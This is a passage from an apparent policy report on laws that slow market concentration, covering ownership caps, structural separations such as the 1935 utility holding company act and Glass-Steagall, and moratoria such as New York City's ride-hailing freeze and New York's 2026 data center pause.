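Nexstar's purchase of Tegna then tested whether the cap could hold. The combined company would reach about 80 percent of households, more than the cap allowed even with the discount. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap and approved the deal. Thirteen state attorneys general and the pay-TV company DirecTV sued under antitrust law and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the appeal in November (Jacobson 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), and the trial is set for July 2027 (Law360,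 *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). General antitrust law has therefore delayed this merger more than the cap that Congress wrote to limit one owner's reach.

In August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap and judge each large merger individually. The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027, unless a court blocks it. In Gomez (2026), *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, the dissenting commissioner argues that only Congress can change the figure. In 2004 Congress removed the 39 percent limit from the FCC's regular reviews, gave owners that exceed it through new licenses or purchases two years to sell stations, and barred the agency from declining to enforce it. The FCC replies that the 2004 law only told it to "modify its rules", and that this power lets it modify them again. The courts haven't ruled, but Gomez's reading fits the details of the law better,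 since a two-year deadline for meeting a limit makes little sense if the agency may abolish that limit whenever it likes.

Opponents of the repeal object for different reasons. A group of unions and nonprofits asked the Ninth Circuit to pause it because they fear for local journalism (Butts 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable and satellite companies, which pay stations for the right to carry their programs, have gone to another appeals court, in Washington, because they expect bigger station groups to charge them more (Jacobson 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

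### Mobile spectrum

Mobile phone companies need radio spectrum, and the government decides how much is available. In the early 1990s each American city had two cellular companies with 25 megahertz (MHz) each, and the FCC was preparing to auction another 120 MHz. In 1994 it guaranteed room for at least four companies by ruling that none could hold more than 45 MHz of the roughly 180 MHz for mobile service in any area.

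The largest new licenses were for 30 MHz. A cellular company that already had 25 MHz in a city could not buy one there, because the total of 55 MHz would have exceeded the cap. New competitors and cellular companies from other parts of the country therefore won these licenses. By 2003, about four in five Americans lived in a county where five or more companies offered service.

The cap did not prevent national consolidation, because a company could hold 45 MHz of spectrum in every city. Regional companies merged to form Verizon Wireless and Cingular, and by 2003 six companies had national networks.

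The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz in 2001 and ended it in January 2003, again choosing to judge each merger individually. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint bought Nextel in 2005, so the six national companies became four within three years. T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three. The FCC's figure for the average local HHI rose from 2,151 in 2003 to 2,848 in 2008.

The timing suggests that the cap had held local concentration down, but doesn't prove it. As people used their phones more, companies needed more spectrum in crowded cities, and some mergers would have been attractive under any rule. The FCC also made the mistake of fixing an amount instead of a percentage. Forty-five MHz was a quarter of the mobile spectrum in 1994 and would be less than a tenth of it today, so the cap would have become stricter every time the government released more. A ceiling of 25 percent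 would have kept room for four companies without putting a fixed limit on each one's capacity.

### Halibut and sablefish

Until the mid-1990s, anyone with a boat could fish for halibut off Alaska. So many people did that the government kept shortening the season, until the main areas opened for only two or three 24-hour periods a year. In 1995 the government replaced this system with individual quotas. It gave each boat owner a permanent share of the yearly catch, based on past landings, and allowed owners to sell their shares.

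Fishing communities worried that a few companies would buy up all the quota, so the program capped how much anyone could acquire. The cap was 0.5 percent of the quota in the main halibut areas and generally 1 percent for sablefish, a valuable deep-water fish. People who had initially received more could keep it.

Ownership consolidated substantially despite the ceilings. About 4,800 people and companies received halibut quota in 1995, and roughly half as many held it 20 years later, a decline of about 3.4 percent a year. The number of sablefish quota holders fell by about a fifth from roughly 1,050. The fleet shrank faster because people no longer needed to land a year's catch in a day. About 3,400 boats landed halibut in 1994, about 2,000 in 1995 and about 1,000 by the mid-2010s.

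A ceiling of 0.5 percent guarantees only that there will be at least 200 owners, so it allowed a far greater decline in their number than the one that took place. Other rules probably did more to slow consolidation. The program tied quota to classes of boat size, so the owners of large boats could not buy up the small boats' shares. It put many small holdings into blocks that owners could not divide, and limited how many blocks each person could hold. Most new buyers also had to be on board when their fish came in, which alone makes it hard to build a fleet because one person can't be on two boats at once.

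The surf clam fishery off the Mid-Atlantic coast adopted tradable quotas in 1990 without a comparable ceiling, and its fleet shrank by more than half in about two years. The comparison is rough, because clam boats are bigger and the industry was already more concentrated, but it fits the view that Alaska's rules as a whole slowed consolidation.

As with milk quotas, later entrants bore much of the cost. In some recent years, newcomers have had to pay more than $50 for the right to land one pound of halibut each year.

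### Ceilings that slow, and ceilings that only stop

How much a ceiling slows concentration depends largely on how far owners are below it when it takes effect. The table compares four ceilings.

| Ceiling | Where owners stood at the start | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, 10% (1994) | Ten largest banks averaged 1.5% | More than sixfold |
| Television, 39% (2004) | Two networks just below 39% | Almost none |
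| Spectrum, 45 MHz (1994) | Local cellular companies had 25 MHz | 1.8 times |
| Halibut, 0.5% (1995) | Average holder had 0.02% | About 24 times |

The spectrum cap did the most to slow concentration. It applied from the time the government began distributing the new licenses, and a company could get more spectrum only by acquiring a license. The television cap limited the networks in the same way, but the UHF discount let other station owners reach up to twice as much of the audience. The old radio limit also seems to have been effective, judging by the consolidation that followed when Congress lifted it.

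The deposit ceiling, by contrast, mostly limited how large a bank could become through mergers, not how quickly it could merge. Banks could merge freely for years before they reached it. By 2008 the five largest held almost half of all bank assets, about what five banks at a 10 percent ceiling would hold, although the ceiling applies to deposits, not assets. Even the size limit was weak, because a bank can exceed it by attracting customers or rescuing a failing rival. The halibut ceiling was even further above owners' starting shares, and the rules about boats and blocks did more than the ceiling to slow concentration there.

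## Forced separation of businesses: electric utilities and investment banking

Unlike a share ceiling, structural separation limits an owner's ability to combine two kinds of business or several unconnected local systems. *Spanish electricity market reform* (Ciarreta, Espinosa and Zurimendi, 2016) uses the term for a Spanish rule that bars electricity generators from holding significant stakes in the company that runs the transmission grid. Some proposals would separate cloud providers from AI developers on the same principle.

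A separation rule can break up a company that a limit on market share would allow, and allow one that the limit would break up. Congress adopted a separation rule for utilities in 1935 that let a company keep its monopoly even if it supplied every home in a city. But a company with only 1 percent of the country's customers, half of them in Oregon and half in Florida, would normally have had to give up one half. Separation reduces national concentration only where firms have grown by combining operations that the rule keeps apart, as American electric utilities had.

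### How a pyramid worked

Early electric companies mostly served a single town. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González 2015) reports that the number of companies generating power fell from about 4,300 to 1,600 during the 1920s. Most of the buyers were holding companies, like those that banks used to get around the limits on branches. They employed engineers that a small utility could not afford, and they could raise money in the national markets. But many of them also bought utilities that were much too far apart to share power.

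*The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that 16 groups produced 76 percent of privately generated electricity between 1929 and 1932. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* names the three largest as J. P. Morgan's United Corporation, Samuel Insull's utilities, and Electric Bond and Share, which together controlled nearly half.

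The owners needed little money to do this because they arranged the companies in a pyramid, with each company holding the controlling shares of the one below. Suppose every company raises half its money from bonds, a quarter from nonvoting preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend, and a quarter from voting common stock. Controlling a company then takes just over half of its common stock.

| Company | Assets | Common stock | Cost of control |
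|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | $1,000 million | $250 million | $125 million |
| Lower holding company | $125 million | $31.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Top holding company | $15.6 million | $3.9 million | $2 million |

The cost of control falls by a factor of eight at each level, so an owner can control a utility worth $1 billion with $2 million. In 1931, the owners of five real groups held control through common stock worth less than 1 percent of the groups' assets.

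The pyramid also multiplied profits and losses. Suppose the utility earns $60 million, bonds pay 5 percent and preferred stock pays 6 percent. The utility pays $40 million to its bondholders and preferred shareholders, which leaves $20 million for common stock, and half of that goes to the lower holding company. After everyone else in the chain is paid, the top company's common shareholders earn 48 percent on their money. If the utility's earnings then fall by a quarter, only $5 million is left for its common stock. The lower holding company receives $2.5 million but owes its bondholders $3.1 million, so it defaults even though the utility can still pay its own debts. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt.

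Holding companies could also harm customers. They sold engineering and management services to their own utilities, in some cases at a profit of 50 to more than 300 percent of cost. State regulators generally set electricity rates to cover a utility's costs, so these charges could end up on customers' bills. States could do little about the companies selling these services because the Supreme Court had restricted state power over interstate business.

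### The "death sentence"

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. Section 11 limited each holding company to a single "integrated" system, meaning connected utilities in one region that local managers could run and regulators could supervise. A company could keep a second system only under narrow conditions, such as its being in an adjoining state. It also had to give up unrelated businesses and could put no more than two layers of companies above a utility. The act generally exempted groups that operated mainly within one state, since state regulators could supervise those.

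Utility executives called Section 11 the "death sentence". The House removed it from its bill, and a compromise version passed only after a scandal over the companies' lobbying, whose cost they could recover from customers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took most of two decades to carry out the law. The companies refused even to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. The SEC then invited them to submit their own plans, but these mostly defended the companies' existing scattered holdings, so in 1940 it opened formal proceedings against the largest groups. One of these, the North American Company, fought its order until the Supreme Court upheld Section 11 in 1946. The breakup was largely complete by 1952. A group typically kept its largest connected system and either sold its other utilities or gave its investors shares in them.

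According to the SEC (1956), 2,314 companies came under the act between 1938 and 1956. Holding companies divested 916 of them, with assets of about $14.9 billion. Another 765 disappeared through mergers or dissolution, 331 left the SEC's supervision through exemptions and similar changes, and 302 remained in 23 groups. Only about half of the divested companies were utilities; the groups had also owned hotels, laundries and a baseball club.

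In Pérez-González's sample of 291 electric utilities, the share belonging to a holding company fell from 86 percent in 1935 to 41 percent in 1955. The 1935 act reversed concentration in the ownership of utilities, which laws of this kind rarely do. Taxes on dividends paid between companies, which Congress introduced in the same period, are another possible explanation for the end of the holding-company pyramids. *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* rejects this explanation because pyramids were already rare outside the utility industry and the act ended the ones within it.

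### What happened to investors and customers

Investors expected to lose from the law. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, found that shares in holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the bill became more likely to pass and rose when it became less likely. Mahoney infers that the subsidiaries' outside shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner. But the same legislation introduced federal regulation of wholesale electricity prices, so some of the fall may reflect investors' expectation that lower prices would reduce profits to the benefit of customers.

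The SEC's chairman later argued in *What Has the Public Utility Holding Company Act Contributed* (McDonald, 1951) that investors had done well. He calculated that the securities of three large groups, including what holders received in the breakup, rose in value by 117, 439 and 479 percent between August 1935 and the fall of 1949, while the Dow Jones utility average rose by 49 percent.

McDonald's figures start on the day the act took effect, after the bill had pushed prices down, so they don't contradict Mahoney's. The SEC also chose the three groups, and the pyramid example shows why securities at the top of a chain recover much faster than the utilities beneath them. McDonald's figures are good evidence that the breakup did not force a ruinous sale, but they do little to show that it made investors richer than they would otherwise have been.

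McDonald also noted that the average residential rate had fallen from 4.14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1938 to 2.88 cents in 1950. But electricity had been getting cheaper for decades. The SEC's 1995 study puts the price, in 1993 dollars, at $4 in 1892, 60 cents in 1930 and 7 cents in 1970, a fall of about 5 percent a year both before and after 1930.

Pérez-González offers a better test. The act forced widely scattered groups to give up more utilities than compact ones, so a group's geography in 1935 helps predict which utilities became independent. Pérez-González used geography as an instrument for independence, as Sadun used council seats to study British stores. Independence raised operating profits by 3 to 4 percent of assets, compared with an average of about 9 percent, and cut the electricity lost on the way to customers by about a fifth. Output per unit of input rose by an estimated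 25 to 35 percent, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be below 10 percent.

Prices did not change systematically, which suggests that shareholders received most of the gain. The exception was utilities whose parent companies had fought the act by arguing that it would cause economic losses. Once independent, these utilities charged less than others, so at least some of the parents were probably protecting income they had been taking from customers.

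The method assumes that, without the breakup, scattered and compact groups would have improved at the same rate. Many parent companies were based in New York or Chicago, so their distant utilities were often in the South and West, which grew quickly during and after the Second World War. That growth may account for part of the estimated gain. Still, given this result, it is hard to argue that the breakup damaged the utilities, as the industry had predicted it would.

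### Repeal and the return of mergers

In the early 1980s the SEC itself recommended repeal, arguing that the act had achieved its purpose, but Congress declined, partly out of concern for consumers. The Cato Institute was more critical, arguing that the act had blocked reorganizations and that the SEC had botched the breakup.

The act was already losing its force. GAO (1991) found that the number of exempt electric holding companies had grown from 45 to 97, and the number of their subsidiaries in other industries from 113 to 1,040. By 1993 exempt companies owned 58 percent of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities, while companies still subject to the full act owned 19 percent. The SEC also interpreted the law more loosely. In 2000 it let American Electric Power, based in Ohio, merge with a company whose utilities were mostly in Texas and Oklahoma. Two years later a federal court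 told the SEC to explain how the merged company could be a connected system in a single region.

Congress repealed the act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006) explains that ordinary antitrust law still applied to utility mergers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must also find that a merger is "consistent with the public interest". Hempling (2023) objects that the commission has approved more than 70 transactions without defining that phrase in terms of industry performance. According to Hempling, multistate and multinational holding companies are replacing the conventional local utility.

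The United States had about 100 publicly traded electric utility companies in the mid-1990s, about 65 in 2005 and about 40 in 2020, so the number fell at least as fast in the decade before the act's repeal as afterwards. Some of the earlier mergers joined neighboring utilities, which the act had always allowed, but weaker enforcement of the act probably mattered too. Repeal also ended a ban on using company money in political campaigns. *Power Play* (Van Orden) uses that change to study whether such contributions influence regulators.

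### Deposits and securities

The Banking Act of 1933, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act, separated commercial banking from investment banking. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks underwrite securities, meaning they buy a company's new bonds or shares and resell them to investors. Many large banks did both in the 1920s, and the act gave them a year to choose. J. P. Morgan & Co. kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

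Supporters of the act worried about a conflict of interest. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a company that it now knows is failing. It can underwrite $10 million of the company's bonds, sell them to its own depositors and have the company repay the loan with the proceeds. The depositors then bear the loss. Senate hearings in 1933 highlighted the danger by showing that National City Bank's securities affiliate had sold the public Peruvian government bonds despite warnings within the bank about Peru's credit.

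If banks had often done this, the bonds they underwrote should have defaulted more often than those underwritten by investment banks, which had no such loans to recover. Kroszner and the economist Raghuram Rajan compared similar bonds from the 1920s and found that those underwritten by commercial banks defaulted less often. Investors seem to have known about the conflict, which pushed banks toward safer issues. Kroszner and Rajan later found that investors paid less for bonds underwritten by a department inside a bank than for those underwritten by a separate affiliate. Requiring banks to use separate affiliates might therefore have dealt with much of the problem without a full ban. However, these studies concern typical bonds and do not show that scandals like National City's were harmless.

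The ban also protected investment banks from competitors. Kroszner and Strahan argue that it encouraged substitutes such as venture capital to grow where banks could not operate. The economists Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders found that when commercial banks returned to underwriting in the 1990s, fees fell, most clearly on smaller and lower-rated bond issues, and the underwriting market became less concentrated.

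Banks returned to investment banking before Congress changed the law, because the Federal Reserve reinterpreted it. The act barred a bank from affiliating with a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a subsidiary was not "engaged principally" in underwriting if restricted securities brought in no more than 5 percent of its revenue. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. Revenue from trading government bonds counted toward a subsidiary's total revenue but not as restricted revenue. A subsidiary with $750 million of revenue from government bonds could earn about $39 million from restricted securities under the 5 percent limit and $250 million under the 25 percent limit. This favored the largest banks, which had the biggest government bond businesses.

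In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, merged with Travelers, which owned a large investment bank, under a temporary exemption. The new company would eventually have had to sell some of its businesses, but in November 1999 Congress repealed the ban on banks affiliating with investment banks.

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the firms at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, were investment banks that had never combined with a large commercial bank, though many people later blamed repeal for the crisis. Kroszner and Strahan point instead to banks' efforts to escape capital requirements, which helped move more than $500 billion of loans off their balance sheets between 2004 and 2007. Repeal had a clearer effect on concentration. During the crisis JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and the old law would have made both purchases much harder.

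### The 1956 decrees and Bell's patents

The Justice Department imposed a different kind of separation on AT&T, the telephone monopoly, through a 1956 consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enforces. No legislature voted on the terms, and they bound only AT&T. The company had to stay within regulated communications and license its patents broadly, according to *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* (Jamison, 2026). Another decree that year required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease.

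AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, and the decree made its nearly 8,000 existing patents available royalty-free. Martin Watzinger and three other economists compared how often later patents cited these patents with how often they cited similar ones that the decree did not cover. Over the first five years, citations of the Bell patents by other companies rose about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

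However, innovation did not increase in telephone equipment. AT&T still owned most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival with free access to the patents had few customers to sell to. In other industries, newcomers could find customers and the decree also kept AT&T from competing with them, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the patents alone.

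Jamison cites the decrees to warn that officials tend to regulate the industries they can see, and thinks it is impossible to know whether the decrees slowed the development of AI. The patent evidence weakens the warning somewhat, since the largest benefits came in fields that the case was not about. The licenses covered inventions Bell Labs had already made, and a company that expected to lose its future patents in the same way would have less reason to invest in research. Bell Labs kept doing groundbreaking work after 1956, but it had a secure telephone monopoly to fund it.

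## Temporary freezes and bans on a method

A moratorium can take effect on the day it becomes law, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission needed most of two decades to break up the utility groups. During a moratorium, officials stop issuing certain new permits for a fixed period, usually while they study an industry or write rules for it. Existing permits stay valid. A ban on a method forbids firms of any size to use a particular technique, such as letting customers pump their own fuel, and normally has no end date.

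Temporary freezes and bans on a method are both pace limits. A freeze is hardest on newcomers, who have no existing permits. Its effect on firms already in the market depends on what the government freezes. If the government stops issuing permits for supermarkets, each chain keeps the stores it has, but if it stops licensing driver-owned vans, the largest delivery company can still grow by hiring drivers away from a smaller one. A ban on a method changes market shares only if some firms would have gained more from the method than others.

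### New York City's freeze on ride-hailing cars

In New York City, a car needs a for-hire vehicle license to carry passengers for Uber or Lyft. The number of licensed cars rose from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to over 120,000 in 2019. According to the City of New York, the ride-hailing companies put so many cars on the road to keep waiting times short that drivers had no passenger for over 40 percent of their working time. Drivers' median earnings fell from $25.78 an hour in September 2016 to $22.90 in October 2017, according to figures cited in *Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019). Legal Planet's *NYC’s Cap on Uber and Lyft Is an Important Step for Cities* (2018) also describes a steep drop in the value of a yellow taxi license and a series of driver suicides linked to financial pressure.

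In August 2018, New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) barred the Taxi and Limousine Commission from issuing new licenses for these cars for 12 months. The law let owners renew existing licenses, and it exempted wheelchair-accessible cars and drivers who had already signed certain lease-to-buy contracts. The freeze limited the number of cars but not the number of drivers, so Uber was soon planning ways around it, CNN (2018) reported.

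The freeze was still in force in 2026. The council had let the commission decide how many licenses to issue after the first year, so the freeze could continue without another vote. In August 2019 the commission extended the freeze and exempted battery-electric cars. It had to review the freeze every six months, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2021 FHV License Review Report and Determination* (2021). The commission removed the electric exemption in June 2021. In 2023 it tried to reopen licensing for electric cars, but a judge blocked the plan, Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported.

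The freeze constrained the industry. Before the freeze, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission counted more than 2,000 cars being added each month. Its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) puts the number of cars at 103,618, 14 percent lower than in August 2019, although trips were still increasing. Almost all the new licenses in the previous year went to wheelchair-accessible cars.

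### Drivers' pay and passengers' fares

The best-known study of pay in this period, *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020), examines a different rule, the minimum that the city required ride-hailing companies to pay drivers for each trip from February 2019. It found that between June 2018 and June 2019 average gross pay rose from $28.27 to $30.75 an hour, fares rose by 5.9 percent and waiting times fell by nearly 18 percent. The freeze and a new state surcharge of up to $2.75 a trip both began between those two dates, so these figures don't isolate the freeze's effect. Fares also rose in Chicago, which had no pay floor.

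Li and colleagues argue that capping the number of cars without setting minimum pay hurts drivers. Suppose a company can attract 60,000 drivers at $24 an hour and 80,000 at $27. Hiring the extra 20,000 means raising everyone's pay, which increases the hourly wage bill from $1.44 million to $2.16 million. Each additional driver costs the company $36 an hour but earns $27. If the city allows only 60,000 cars, the company can pay $24 and keep the difference.

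A pay floor of $27 has the opposite effect. The company has to pay each driver $27 however few it uses, so an additional driver costs it $27 instead of $36, which gives it a reason to hire more. In the model, passengers also gain because cars arrive sooner. New York had both rules from 2019, and the floor probably accounts for most of the increase in pay. The freeze may have helped by preventing new drivers from taking a share of the same trips, but nobody has separated its effect from the floor's.

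The companies also got around the floor by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income, and the commission adopted rules against the practice in June 2025.

Some of the gain from scarce licenses went to owners who leased out their licensed cars. When the commission tried to reopen licensing in 2023, its spokesman said this would help drivers "stuck in predatory leasing arrangements". The Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, opposed the plan and wanted rules on leasing instead. AIER, a free-market research institute, had objected earlier that the cap was in effect an occupational license for existing drivers. Passengers' waiting times suffered little, with an average wait of 5.4 minutes in January 2026, within the range since 2018.

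### Uber, Lyft and would-be competitors

In October 2018 Uber and Lyft together had 87 percent of New York City's ride-hailing market, according to the Center for New York City Affairs (2018). *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024) reports that two smaller companies, Juno and Via, left in 2019 and 2021, and that Uber's share has been about 75 percent and Lyft's about 25 percent since 2019. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 6,250.

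The freeze was probably not the main reason for this. A larger ride-hailing network is more efficient because an empty car is more likely to be near the next passenger. Rosaia estimates that merging the two companies would reduce traffic by about 10 percent, though higher prices would cost riders $82 million a year. This advantage favors a few large networks in any city, and Uber and Lyft also control the market in American cities that never froze licenses.

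The pay floor may have added to the advantage of the larger company. The city's formula for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip was:

pay = ($0.631 × 7.5 miles + $0.287 × 30 minutes) ÷ share of working time spent carrying passengers

Rosaia measured that share at 56 percent for the busier company and 46 percent for the other. Under the formula, the busier company would owe its driver about $23.80 and the other about $29. Lyft complained that this favored Uber. The city began with a single rate of 58 percent for the whole industry, which avoided the problem while it applied.

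The freeze made it harder for a new company to enter, because it could not bring its own cars and had to attract drivers who already had licensed ones. In 2021 the scooter company Revel announced a service with 50 of its own electric cars, relying on the exemption that the commission removed that June. Revel still launched the service but closed it in 2024. Uber could get around the shortage more easily by forwarding ride requests to yellow taxis, which are licensed separately. In one recent month it sent them more than 800,000 requests in Manhattan.

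The freeze also hurt some of the smallest incumbents. Livery companies, the neighborhood car services that people book by phone, needed licenses to replace cars they had lost. When the commission declined to issue any in March 2022, their leaders feared a "death sentence" for a shrinking business, THE CITY's *Bumpy Road Ahead for Livery Cabs* (2022) reported. The freeze, which began partly as a response to Uber's growth, left Uber's share of the ride-hailing market unchanged and kept some of its smaller competitors from recovering.

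### Bans on self-service fuel

New Jersey banned self-service fuel in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. New Jersey's stated reason was safety. But by his own later account, station owner Irving Reingold had opened a 24-pump self-service station in Hackensack and charged 18.9 cents a gallon while his competitors charged 21.9. Their trade association then persuaded the legislature to outlaw self-service. Oregon's statute eventually listed many reasons, including that self-service contributes to unemployment, particularly among young people. Oregon was therefore openly trying to hold back a labor-saving method as well as prevent fires.

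The bans probably preserved jobs. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek studied American stations from 1977 to 1992, when self-service was spreading, and found that self-service stations had about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. The saving in labor was limited because a self-service station still needs someone to take payment and watch the pumps.

Drivers paid for these jobs through higher prices, although low fuel taxes kept fuel in New Jersey cheaper than in neighboring states until 2016. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo compared the gap between retail and wholesale prices and estimated that the bans added 3 to 5 cents a gallon, or $15 to $25 a year for someone who buys 500 gallons. Only two states had bans, so anything else unusual about those states could distort the estimate. However, the economist Vitor Melo found a similar effect in Oregon, which allowed self-service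 around the clock in its least populated counties in 2018. He estimated that prices there fell by about 4 cents a gallon.

There is less evidence on station size. When most small dealers ran repair garages, they could pump fuel between jobs at little cost, while a busy 24-pump station had to hire several people. At that time, a ban on self-service protected small stations from large ones. Today a small station is more often a shop with one cashier who can't easily leave the register, so the same ban may cost the small station more per gallon. Oregon first relaxed its ban for rural counties at night, when drivers often could not find an attendant on duty.

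The bans also did not keep large sellers out. Costco, for example, sells fuel in both states and employs attendants to pump it. A ban on self-service takes away one advantage of a large station but leaves the others, such as buying fuel in bulk and making money from a shop. Oregon legalized self-service throughout the state in August 2023. Stations in the more populated counties must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps.

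### The 2026 pause on data centers in New York State

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services, are the latest target of moratoria. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, the state's environmental department must stop processing its discretionary permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. The pause covers applications that were incomplete on the day of the order, so developers could not avoid it by filing quickly.

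The order has several gaps. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the environmental department can go ahead. A developer could also avoid the order by planning a site of 49 megawatts, much as French retailers built warehouses that the store law did not cover.

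The length of the pause is also unclear. The governor said it would last up to one year, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported the same. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study.

New York had four very large data centers in operation and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. As of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the grid, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

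The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would impose a one-year halt on new permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, along with new electricity and water rates and labor protections, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Projects already under construction are exempt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. On December 2 the bill was still on its way to the governor, and environmental groups and many upstate residents were urging her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

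### Freezes in other places, and the reasons for them

Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in April 2026, before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists a Texas moratorium of August 3, pending a state audit, among measures other states were considering or drafting.

Cities and counties have acted faster. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most intended the pause to last only while they wrote development standards. One Maryland county adopted a two-year pause.

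State legislatures have mostly chosen milder measures. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data center bills and resolutions adopted in 2026 sessions by the end of July. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations, 9 cut back existing incentives, and 12 involved studies or data collection.

Hochul gave electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land as her reasons. Bills are a concern because utilities can spread the cost of new lines over all their customers. If a utility spends $100 million on lines for one data center and divides the cost among a million customers, each pays $100 for lines they don't need. New York is considering a fund that would make developers pay for such improvements in advance. If it works, it would protect other customers from these costs without limiting construction.

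Building unions tried to stop the New York bill at the last minute, warning that it would mean fewer jobs and send data centers elsewhere, according to Newsday. Critics of the governor's order said it would drive investment out of the state, WAMC (2026) reported. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund argued for statewide standards because separate municipal rules could push projects from one town to another.

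These warnings are plausible because a data center, unlike a supermarket or a taxi, can serve customers hundreds of miles away. But the order is less than five months old, and the claim that projects will leave still rests on predictions. It would be better supported if a developer abandoned a New York site and started building the same capacity elsewhere. Withdrawn applications are not enough, because developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once.

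Even a complete halt in New York would barely slow the national industry. At the end of 2025, the New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

### What the pauses might do to concentration

None of the state and local freezes aims to reduce concentration. Bernard found that state legislators focused on data centers as physical installations, and that their bills contained almost no objections to AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium that would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections, but it too would apply to every company regardless of market share.

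The freezes could still affect concentration by accident. If they spread to many states, existing data centers would become more valuable, as licensed cars did in New York City, and the companies that already own the most computing capacity would gain an advantage over newcomers. Differing local rules could add to that advantage because they burden small companies more. But the 50-megawatt threshold exempts small operators and blocks the kind of site that the largest companies build. If those companies are growing fastest, a widespread freeze would slow them more than their rivals.

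For now, companies can build in other states, so neither effect is likely to be large. Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will do much to slow construction while AI companies need more computing capacity to justify their valuations.

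## Who keeps such laws in force, and what ends them

New York City's freeze on ride-hailing licenses was meant to last one year and is now in its ninth. Many laws that slow concentration last much longer. The table lists sixteen of them by start date.

| Law | Start | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on where banks could operate | 19th century | 1997 | State legislatures, then Congress |
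| U.S. tobacco quotas | 1930s | 2004 | Congress, with a buyout |
| Ban on banks affiliating with investment banks | 1933 | 1999 | Congress, after regulators had loosened it |
| U.S. limits on utility holding companies | 1935 | 2005 | Congress, after weak enforcement |
| National television cap | 1941 | January 2027, unless a court intervenes | Federal Communications Commission |
| New Jersey's ban on self-service fuel | 1949 | In force | – |
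| Oregon's ban on self-service fuel | 1951 | 2023 | State legislature |
| India's reserved products | 1967 | 2015 | Government, in stages |
| Canada's dairy quotas | Early 1970s | In force | – |
| French permits for large stores | 1973 | In force, with amendments | – |
| Japan's Large-Scale Retail Store Law | 1974 | 2000 | Legislature, after American trade pressure |
| Nebraska's Initiative 300 | 1982 | 2006 | Federal courts |
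| European milk quotas | 1984 | 2015 | Expiry date |
| U.S. mobile spectrum cap | 1994 | 2003 | Federal Communications Commission |
| South Dakota's Amendment E on corporate farming | 1998 | 2003 | Federal courts |
| New York City's freeze on ride-hailing licenses | 2018 | In force | – |

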